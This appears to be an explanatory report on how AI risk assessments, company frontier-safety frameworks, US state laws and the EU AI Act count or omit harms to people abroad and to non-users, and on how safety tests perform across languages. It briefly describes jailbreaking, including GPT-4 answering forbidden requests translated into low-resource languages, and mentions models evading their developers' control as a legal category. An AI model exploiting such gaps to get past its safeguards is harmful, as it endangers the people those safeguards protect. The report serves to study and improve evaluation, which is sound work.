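# Whose harms count when AI risk assessments cross national borders

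## How a risk assessment decides whose harm counts

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgment of how likely an AI system is to cause harm, how bad that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Companies make these judgments before releasing a model, and governments make them when deciding which systems to regulate. The assessors usually work in one country, but the system can affect people in many others, including people who have never used it. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection algorithms that are trained on data from high-income countries and misdiagnose patients across the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia), whose darker skin tones and different disease profiles are missing from the data. An assessor who tested the algorithms only on patients like those in the data might find little wrong.

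### Three decisions

Whose harm counts depends on three kinds of decision. When a company evaluates its model, it uses test results and scenarios of misuse or malfunction to decide how dangerous the model is. In a deployment review, reviewers consider that evaluation, the safeguards and the expected benefits to decide whether and how to release the model. When a government sets national AI policy, it considers evidence about many systems, along with its economic and security aims, to decide which harms the law will cover and who is accountable for them.

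For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the evaluation consists largely of capability tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that these tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Risk also depends on where people use the model and whom it affects. Consequential deployment decisions still rest on the test results, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes.

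Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published its procedure for such decisions. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires staff to draft a Risk Report explaining whether, and why, a model's benefits justify its risks. The chief executive and a designated officer then make the final decision. The company commits to judging costs and benefits from the perspective of "the world at large", which appears to include everyone abroad. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

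National policies differ more. Oweke writes that Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, India relies on non-binding guidelines, and Brazil has a risk-based bill before its Chamber of Deputies. The White House wants a federal law instead of separate state laws.

Assessors largely determine whose harm counts at the start of a risk assessment. Risk-management standards generally begin with planning, in which the assessor sets the boundaries of the exercise and the criteria for acceptable risk. The assessor then lists hazards, estimates their likelihood and severity, compares the estimates with the criteria, and adds safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues stress that planning determines which kinds of impact get attention and which people the assessor consults. The estimates will probably omit harm to anyone the planners overlooked.

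### People abroad and people who never use the system

A foreign population consists of people who live outside the country whose company or government makes the assessment, whatever their citizenship. People living in Canada, for example, are a foreign population in an American assessment but not in a Canadian one. A non-user, or third party, is someone whom an AI system affects but who neither uses it nor agreed to its use.

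These groups overlap but are not the same. Someone in Delhi who dictates to an American company's speech-recognition software is a foreign user, and such software can work worse for foreign users than its test scores suggest. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews three academic audits of commercial face and speech services in India. In all three, services that performed well on Western benchmarks performed much worse on Indian faces or voices.

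An American is a domestic non-user if a stranger uses an American company's video generator to put their face into a pornographic video. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of foreign non-users. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue. The outlets needed the search engine to reach readers, but they did not operate the ranking system and had no say in the change.

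Safeguards that help users may not help other people the system affects. For example, a warning on the screen may help a user in Delhi if it is in a language she reads, but it does nothing for a person who never sees the screen.

Harm to non-users is common, at least in publicly reported incidents. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 reported incidents by hand and found that most harmed people who had not deliberately interacted with the system. Malicious use, much of it deepfakes, contributed to 198 incidents. The benefits went mainly to users and developers, who had chosen the technology and bore relatively little of its risk.

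Incident databases favour events that make good news stories, such as deepfakes, so they may overstate the share of harm that falls on non-users. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents across AI more broadly, in which the great majority of harm fell on the person using the system. The tilt towards non-users may therefore be particular to generative AI. Li and colleagues recorded the type of output, who suffered, the kind of harm and what went wrong, but not where the victims lived. Their data therefore allows a rough estimate of the share of harm that falls on non-users, but no estimate of the share that falls on people abroad.

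*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to AI risks. Respondents rated users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable and companies that supply computing infrastructure as the least vulnerable. Affected stakeholders include members of the public who may never use an AI system directly.

Drawing on the ethics of risk, Douglas et al. (2025) distinguish those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. One person can be all three, as when a developer uses her own product, but a foreign non-user is often only exposed. Douglas et al. connect this to the idea of domination in republican political theory, which holds that people are wronged when they are subject to another's decision without a say in it. Even a careful and well-meaning assessor would not fully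 answer that complaint, because the people exposed would still have no say.

### A formula for the net value of a release

A simple formula shows where in an assessment a group can disappear:

V = Σ w × (B − p × H)

V is the net value of releasing the system, and Σ means the sum over all groups of people considered. For each group, B is the benefit it receives, p is the probability that the harm occurs, and H is the size of the harm if it does, so p times H is the expected harm. The weight w is how much the group's interests count, from zero (not at all) to one (in full). If V is positive, the assessor judges that the release does more good than harm.

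Safety engineers have long expressed risk as severity times likelihood, and Ziosi and colleagues list weighted sums among the standard ways to combine several risks. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes quantifying an application's risk first, then balancing its benefits against its detriments.

The weight multiplies a group's gains as well as its losses. An assessor who ignores people abroad leaves out both the patients a medical model would cure and those it would misdiagnose, so counting foreigners in full can make a release look better or worse. The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the groups. If all of Turkey is one group, the convenience to millions of people searching the web can hide the losses of a few newspapers. Users and non-users in the same country therefore need separate terms, or at least separate examination.

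Few companies weigh the total harms of their AI systems against the total benefits. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and either omit the overall balance or leave it implicit. Some harms are also hard to weigh against benefits. Discrimination and loss of privacy have no obvious common unit with productivity gains, and many people hold that certain harms are impermissible however much others benefit. Regulators sometimes also set limits that apply regardless of benefit. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing must stay below one in a billion per flight-hour, however popular the route is.

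### Five ways to drop out

A risk assessment may leave out a group's harm because the group falls outside its scope, the set of people whose harm it considers. Economists call the question of whom to include "standing". *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) divides it into where the boundary runs, who inside it counts, and which of their preferences count. A cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule that covers only a country's residents would leave out a loss in Kenya if the rule were made elsewhere. On paper, AI risk standards cover more people. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one standard lists affected communities and society at large, and another, which uses driverless cars as its example, lists pedestrians and disability advocates. Both lists sort people by role, so the assessor must still decide whether to include a pedestrian in Lagos as well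 as one in San Francisco.

Losses can also fall below a threshold, the number of deaths or amount of loss above which a harm triggers special duties. If a duty begins at a fixed number of deaths, a system that kills fewer people does not trigger it, however badly it hurts one small community. Anthropic reserves its scaling policy for catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects. The Turkish newspapers' losses would fall far below that level. A threshold can exclude such losses without mentioning nationality, though other duties may still cover them.

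Sometimes the group is in scope and the harm is large, but the assessor records a low probability because nobody tested for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with the auditing organisation Eticas, counted fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published over ten years on AI systems in use across the Global South. Eticas examined a child-welfare model in one Latin American country that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The model often scored children unlike any in its training data, and in practice it detected poverty. The case shows how a model can produce confident scores for people about whom its developers had no evidence, although it is not an example of cross-border harm, because the children lived in the country that ran the system.

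A risk assessment can discount foreign harm more openly by giving it a small weight. For example, a government might value a death abroad at a tenth of a death at home. Gayer and Viscusi (2016) observe that a policy can gain domestic benefits by imposing costs on foreigners, and mention defence and border protection. The less weight people abroad receive, the more of these policies will count as improvements.

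Finally, a risk assessment can fully count a group before release, yet the group can have no protection or remedy afterwards, as when a company hires moderators for one language and not for another. The best-known example is Myanmar, where Facebook grew quickly with few people monitoring what spread on it. Safety engineers distinguish the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains once they are in place, and a release decision normally relies on the lower figure. Where the safeguards do not work, people face a risk closer to the higher figure. National law may not fill the gap. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where countries had active frameworks, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. These figures measure government activity rather than redress for victims, but victims can hardly rely on rules that no one has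 put into practice.

Fixing one of these faults may leave another in place. If the assessor has set a group's probability of harm to zero, raising the group's weight from a tenth to one still leaves its losses out of the sum. Only the group's benefits count for more, which makes the release look better.

### On purpose or by oversight

Some exclusions have reasons behind them. Dobes, in *A Cross-Border Perspective on 'Standing' in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes the usual national practice as counting everyone in a country's society, or at least its legal citizens. The apparent rationale is that benefits should count only for those who pay for a project through their taxes. An official can defend that reasoning, though one can object that it doesn't deal well with foreigners whom a project harms.

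American securities law also excludes some harms by design. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so they have to report harm to outsiders only when it threatens the company's finances. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to company filings and found that half involved a type of risk the company did not disclose before or after the event. The filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news environment. The Turkish outlets' loss of traffic was among the omissions. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student user to die, and Alphabet's filings did cover that type of risk. The study cannot show whether the omitted harms had no financial effect on the companies or had one that the companies did not disclose.

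Other exclusions happen because nobody raised the matter. Johansson and de Rus (2015), in *On the Treatment of Foreigners and Foreign-Owned Firms in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, searched the literature and the most influential guidelines and found no sign that anyone had addressed how to treat foreigners. Analysts tended to overlook them, even though Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, had named foreigners as a problem case decades earlier. There is a similar omission in AI safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports on 2,182 safety papers whose abstracts tend to describe what a model does, such as producing a bad output, rather than whom it affects. None named Black communities, and it seems unlikely that the researchers all decided to leave them out.

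The remedies differ accordingly. Moving an official who believes that foreigners should not count takes an argument about what people owe to those abroad, or a law that changes the official's duties, rather than more testing. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) argues that whether American climate rules should include benefits to other countries is a policy decision that economic method cannot settle. For securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues suggest either requiring companies to report their effects on other people or having public authorities fine them for the harm so that it matters to investors.

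An oversight calls for more routine measures, such as a line in the guidelines, a test in another language or a budget for auditors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that oversight in the Global South is missing because no one prioritises it, and that development banks and foundations could change this by making independent evaluation a condition of their funding. However, the two kinds of exclusion can be hard to tell apart once someone has pointed out the gap. Eticas delivered its report on the child-welfare model in March 2020, but no one has released it. The findings became public only in 2026, when Eticas described them without naming the country.

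## Which deaths and losses company frameworks and laws count

Most definitions that trigger special duties for frontier models set no condition on where the victims live. A company applying California's law can count a death in Lagos just as it would count one in Los Angeles. The main exception is the European Union, which ties its definition to effects on its own market. American companies and legislators usually set a minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage instead, and some also list the kinds of misuse or malfunction that qualify. Those limits exclude more of the harm to some foreign populations than to others.

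### Company frameworks

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's older definition of catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic has since dropped the figures. Version 3.4 of its scaling policy gives "catastrophic risk" its "plain meaning", referring generally to the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause. A footnote still sets a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which must have the potential to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. By official counts, that pandemic killed more than seven million people, in nearly every country.

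A plain-meaning standard can help people abroad because it lets a reviewer treat the collapse of a small state as a catastrophe without first estimating its cost in money. But the reviewer can also decide that the collapse is a regional misfortune, and an outsider will struggle to show that this decision broke the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes Anthropic's new Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

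OpenAI has two definitions of large-scale harm, and their financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least 200. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has much lower thresholds. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Neither definition depends on where the victims are.

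Suppose a model helps criminals destroy $2 billion of property in Ghana. The loss would meet the second framework's threshold but fall far below the first's. When OpenAI (2026) published the second framework in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. It relied on the Preparedness Framework again in September, when it judged that the safeguards on its Astra model sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The figures may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

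In practice, OpenAI's staff test each model and place it in a capability tier, rather than estimating a death toll for each release. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the second of three tiers if, for example, it can automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems with decent defences. A model that can only break into badly defended systems might stay in the first tier, even though a hospital or power company in a poorer country may run such systems. For harmful manipulation, which includes election interference, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

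Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also assesses risk by capability. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities a model would need, which it calls critical capability levels. For misuse, the levels concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and the descriptions of these domains name no country or population. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, adds lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable under the framework. Google therefore has to identify harm to people abroad that requires no exceptional capability, such as harm from a wrong diagnosis, in its other reviews.

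Google DeepMind describes the safety of frontier models as "a global public good", yet its reviewers may consider what other public models can do. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and an independent trust must approve a release that depends heavily on it, and the company has promised to acknowledge when a model's risk is high in absolute terms. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but someone in Dhaka bears the combined risk from all of them, and no one may be accountable for that total if each developer measures only the risk it adds.

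China's closest counterpart is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It has "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. Assessors consider a model's abilities, the setting in which people use it, and the source of the threat. The framework addresses severe risks to public safety and national security. "National security" suggests one state's interests more than "people" does, although a red line on biological weapons would also protect foreigners.

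### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or to commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

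The statute refers to "people", so a victim's nationality and address do not matter. The list of events is more likely to exclude harm abroad. If a medical chatbot's advice killed 60 patients, whether in Kenya or in Fresno, there would be enough deaths, but they would not count because bad medical advice is not on the list. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small events, such as software misreading scans in one clinic after another.

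SB 53 has a lower bar for some incidents that have already happened. A developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services if it loses control of a frontier model and even one person, anywhere in the world, dies or is physically injured as a result. The same duty applies if an intruder steals the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and someone is harmed as a result.

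Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, as a committee of the California State Assembly recorded in September 2025. They added several exemptions, folded a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Those audits could have provided another chance to notice that a developer had overlooked a foreign population.

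New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, largely follows California's wording, including its figure of more than 50 people. Ireri and colleagues give the test from the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with legislators, and it takes effect in January 2027. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, but the victims can be elsewhere.

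California's definition is becoming something of an American standard. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that legislators adopt a definition consistent with it. The company already handles SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it too works with two definitions at once. Governments that copy the Californian text will also have to decide whether to copy its exemptions.

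### Lawful activity of the federal government

SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk any risk that comes from "lawful activity of the federal government", an exemption that matters especially to people outside the United States.

If an American agency had a frontier model attack a foreign power grid without meaningful human oversight, and 80 hospital patients died when the electricity failed, the cyberattack would be on the statute's list and the deaths would exceed its threshold. But if the operation was lawful, the developer would not have to treat the risk of it as catastrophic. (An airstrike that officers planned with a model's help and approved themselves would probably not be on the list anyway.) The act does not specify which country's law determines whether an operation is lawful. A Californian court would presumably apply American law, but the country attacked might consider the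 operation a crime.

There is a good legal argument for the exemption. American states have very little power to regulate federal operations, and a state law that tried to would invite a court challenge. The exemption applies equally to victims at home and abroad, but federal agencies direct offensive cyber operations mainly at foreign targets. Most of the people whose deaths it removes from the count are therefore likely to be foreigners, who cannot vote for the government using the model. The lawful operations of other governments have no matching exemption, so the developer would have to count the risk if the French army ran the same attack.

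### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss for a "systemic risk". The risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of a general-purpose model and have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can result from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". Read literally, this leaves out a campaign that uses a model to disrupt an election in Ghana and has no effect in Europe.

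Much of the protection will still reach people in other countries. If a provider trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons, it will refuse in Accra as well as in Paris, as long as the company sells the same model in both places. Safeguards that people have to operate locally don't extend to other countries automatically. For example, a team that watches for election interference in French and German doesn't protect voters who discuss politics in Twi.

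Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. It also applies to deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) based in the EU, and to foreign providers and deployers if people use their system's output there. Its scope includes "affected persons that are located in the Union", such as a Kenyan student in Berlin but not a German engineer living in Nairobi. Because the act mainly regulates systems sold or used in the EU, a European company may be able to export a system that it could not legally sell at home.

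The reporting rules have a similar gap. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system on the Union market must report a serious incident, which can be a single death, to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. This rule does not identify an authority to receive a report of a death in Dakar, which is outside the Union.

Article 27 is more open to counting harms to people abroad. It requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. These organizations must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, the specific harms those people might suffer, and how the organization will respond if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The article does not limit these groups to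 residents of the Union, and such a limit would make no sense for some uses. For example, when a consulate uses AI to help examine visa applications, almost all the applicants are foreigners living abroad.

The EU AI Act is less clear about what a French bank owes loan applicants in Senegal. The bank is a deployer in the EU, so it has a duty to assess, and the applicants are among the people affected. But a lawyer for the bank could argue that Article 2 covers affected persons only if they are in the EU. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk systems, which include this duty, until as late as December 2027.

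### Why a fixed sum favours rich countries

A rule can ignore nationality and still count losses in some countries more readily than in others. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that empties the savings accounts of a million people. If each person had $20,000, the loss is $20 billion, twenty times California's $1 billion threshold. If each had $200, the loss is $200 million, which is below the threshold even though a million people have still lost all their savings.

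Ireri and colleagues, many of whom work at African research organisations, propose measuring economic loss against the size of the economy that suffers it. Their definition of critical harm requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or a loss equal to 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year. With L for the loss, the economic test is:

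L ≥ 0.05 × GDP

In a $10 billion economy, a loss of $500 million is 5% of GDP, so it exactly meets the 5% test but is half of what a $1 billion test requires. The table compares the proposal with the two fixed sums, taking "hundreds of billions" to mean at least $200 billion.

| Size of the economy (GDP) | Loss that meets the 5% test | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
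|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $500 million | 10% | 2,000% |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | 5% | 1,000% |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 1% | 200% |
| $4 trillion | $200 billion | 0.025% | 5% |
| $30 trillion (about the size of the US) | $1.5 trillion | 0.003% | 0.7% |

In much of Africa, economies are too small for losses to reach OpenAI's higher figure. By World Bank estimates for 2024, Kenya's GDP was roughly $120 billion, Uganda's a little over $50 billion and Rwanda's about $14 billion. An attack that cost all three countries a full year's output would still fall short of $200 billion. The comparison is imperfect, because GDP measures a year's production and a disaster can also destroy buildings, savings and other wealth built up over decades. Even so, a purely economic disaster in Rwanda alone seems very unlikely to qualify.

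The African proposal's financial threshold, 5% of GDP, equals the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 for a country with a GDP of $20 billion. For larger economies, the proposal's threshold is harder to meet. Rwanda would benefit from the proposal, since 5% of its GDP is about $700 million, but Kenya would need a loss of about $6 billion, six times what California requires. The proposal is also stricter about deaths, requiring thousands where California requires more than 50. It therefore improves on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for nearly every country, but on SB 53 only for the smallest economies, and only for financial losses.

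Defenders of fixed thresholds can point out that the companies and legislatures count deaths as well as dollars. Fifty-one deaths meet California's test whether they occur in Malawi or in California, and whatever the victims earned. This is a strong reply for weapons and other lethal dangers, which are the main concern of these texts. It is weaker for an attack on a mobile-money network, which could ruin many people without causing any deaths that investigators could trace to it. Deaths are also harder to count in some places. The World Health Organization reported in 2021 that countries in its African region register only about one death in ten. Low registration matters little when a company forecasts risks before a release, but it could matter a good deal when someone has to establish afterwards that an incident killed more than 50 people.

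A percentage threshold is also unfair, because it undercounts people who live in large economies. An American loss of $1 trillion would fail the 5% test, even if it bankrupted millions of households. The test can overlook poor people too. The Indian state of Bihar has more than 120 million inhabitants and an annual output of roughly $115 billion. India's GDP is close to $4 trillion, so Bihar could lose a whole year's output without reaching 5% of it. If Bihar were an independent country, a loss of about $6 billion would meet the test. The test also misses losses spread across many countries, such as an attack that costs each of forty countries 2% of its GDP.

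A legislature could avoid the worst of both problems by counting losses that reach $1 billion or 5% of the affected country's GDP, whichever is lower. The threshold would be about $700 million in Rwanda and $1 billion in Kenya, India and the United States, so losses in Bihar would count once they reached $1 billion. This would not help poor communities whose losses are too small for either test. A measure based on how many people lose a large part of their income or savings would better reflect what makes such losses terrible, though a company would find it harder to estimate in advance.

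Ireri and colleagues narrow their definition further with two conditions. Frontier AI must be a necessary part of what magnifies an existing danger, and the harm must arrive quickly enough to overwhelm a society's normal ways of coping. A gradual loss of livelihoods would not meet the second condition, even if the loss eventually exceeded 5% of GDP.

### Third parties in the rules for models

Catastrophic-risk thresholds are too high to cover a single deepfake or the defamation of one stranger. Companies address such harms partly through documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and these documents set no minimum number of victims.

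Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users), whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. When it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. When a request might lead to harm, Anthropic wants Claude to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it would fall only on people who have consented to it. None of these considerations depends on nationality, and the last gives more weight to harm to non-users, who have given no such consent.

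OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the versions published in late 2025, the company committed to the principle that no one should use its models, in any deployment, for grave harms such as war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance. A government that used the models for mass surveillance of a foreign population would violate that principle just as plainly as one that used them on its own citizens. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and kept harm minimisation among its central values.

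Both companies tell their models to avoid harming non-users, but neither lets non-users instruct the model. If a man asks a chatbot to help him find his former partner's new address, she cannot tell it why he should not have the address. The model has only his account, and if she lives abroad it may also miss local signs of danger that a neighbour would recognise. It could still refuse, under a rule that protects her even though the harm would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. However, Anthropic's constitution applies only to its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

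## Whether safety tests find harm in other languages and places

A company can instruct its model not to harm third parties, but it has to test whether the model follows that instruction, and most of the tests are in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) is a brief from the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

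### How a test becomes evidence

Testers usually begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm with a model and how. They turn the scenario into prompts or tasks and record what the model does. A person or another AI model grades each response. The testers then compare the grades with a passing threshold, such as a maximum share of harmful answers, and the result goes into the deployment review.

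Each of these steps assumes a language and a place. Testers in London who want to know whether a model will help a fraudster might imagine a fake email from a bank. In East Africa, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) points out, the scam might involve a mobile-money platform and a local language. If the London testers translated their prompts into Swahili, the prompts would still be about emails from banks. A grader who had never used mobile money might also miss a common trick, in which a stranger politely asks for the return of a payment he never made.

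The pass mark can also depend on the setting. For dangerous abilities such as weapons design, testers try to measure "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they could find without it. A person who reads only Telugu can probably find less online than a person who reads English, so the same answer may give the Telugu reader more uplift. The Forum recommends working out a separate baseline for each language.

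An average can also hide a failure. Suppose 95% of the prompts are in English and 5% are in Swahili, and a model responds acceptably to 99% of the English prompts but only half of the Swahili ones. Its overall score is:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 96.6%

The model would meet a 95% pass mark while failing half the tests in Swahili. Reporting results separately for each language, as the Forum also recommends, would reveal the problem.

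### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test of how well safeguards work across languages, with government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Native speakers checked the translated prompts, which numbered more than 6,000.

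The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes gave them to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and then people did. Where the grades differed, the human grade counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues do not say which was which. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Swahili, but every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of them handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other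 language, by about 8% and 14%.

The automated grader was less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Suppose a developer used only the automated grader, and it passed 90% of the Japanese answers. If every disagreement were a harmful answer that the grader had wrongly passed, the correct pass rate would be about 71%. The real error would probably be smaller, since graders can also be too strict. In the most common type of disagreement, though, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the automated grader accepted the answer.

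In one prompt, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader passed the answer because it was factual and included a warning. The human grader failed it for seeming to endorse and enable the test. The man is a non-user, and the threat to his privacy would have gone unnoticed with only an automated grader.

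Translation sometimes changed what a prompt was testing. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. They noticed that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described anything illegal, because Eliot's Canadian copyright expired in 2016. Testers who start from English prompts can also miss harms that have no English equivalent. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes an exercise run in late 2024 by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. People from across Asia tried to provoke biased answers. According to the Forum, more than 350 participants from nine countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

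The joint test is weak evidence about today's models. It was finished by February 2025, when the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) appeared, and both models tested are now far behind the best. The results also come from a single run in each language, with few graders. The institutes' findings on translation and grading are likely to stay useful longer than the percentages.

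Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2023, when a team at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer forbidden requests by translating them into Zulu and other languages with little text online. Recent evidence suggests that developers have not fully fixed it. The Forum reports that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages, citing among its evidence a May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* The UN panel concluded in July 2026 that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The Forum notes that it is still unclear whether the fault lies in the models, in the filters that companies put around them, or in both. Testers would have to examine the model and the finished product separately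 to find out.

### Dangerous knowledge outside English

Tests of whether models help with weapons and advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. This can lead testers to underestimate a model's abilities, since some of the relevant technical literature is in other languages. Testers may also misjudge how dangerous an answer is, because the danger depends partly on local rules. An answer about using biological materials may be of little use to an attacker in a country where suppliers have to check who buys them, but could be a serious help in a country without such checks.

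Better tests would be hard to build. Each one needs people who are fluent in the language and expert in a field such as chemistry or computer security. The prompts may contain information that would help an attacker, so every extra translator increases the risk of a leak. Export rules can also prevent a developer from showing the prompts to a qualified reviewer in another country.

Because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests full testing for the highest-priority languages, basic testing for more of them, and a minimum safety standard for those with few resources. Developers would set priorities partly by the number of speakers and the presence of dangerous groups. These criteria are sensible for finding attackers, but they could leave speakers of a small language in a peaceful country with the least protection from ordinary errors.

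### The same model in a different clinic

A test in the right language can still be designed for the wrong setting. Ireri and colleagues use two terms from earlier research on algorithmic fairness to explain why. Evaluators fall into the "framing trap" when they test a model's outputs and ignore the institutions, equipment and social norms around the model. They fall into the "portability trap" when they assume a system that works safely in one society will do so in another. The UN panel mentions an AI assistant in a national health app that diagnosed 93% of patients correctly in initial triage, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product, which therefore made about twice as many errors.

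Ireri and colleagues break severe risks into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it cause harm) and exposure (where the two meet). They apply this to African healthcare, where a model may work alongside very few staff. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million initiative to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

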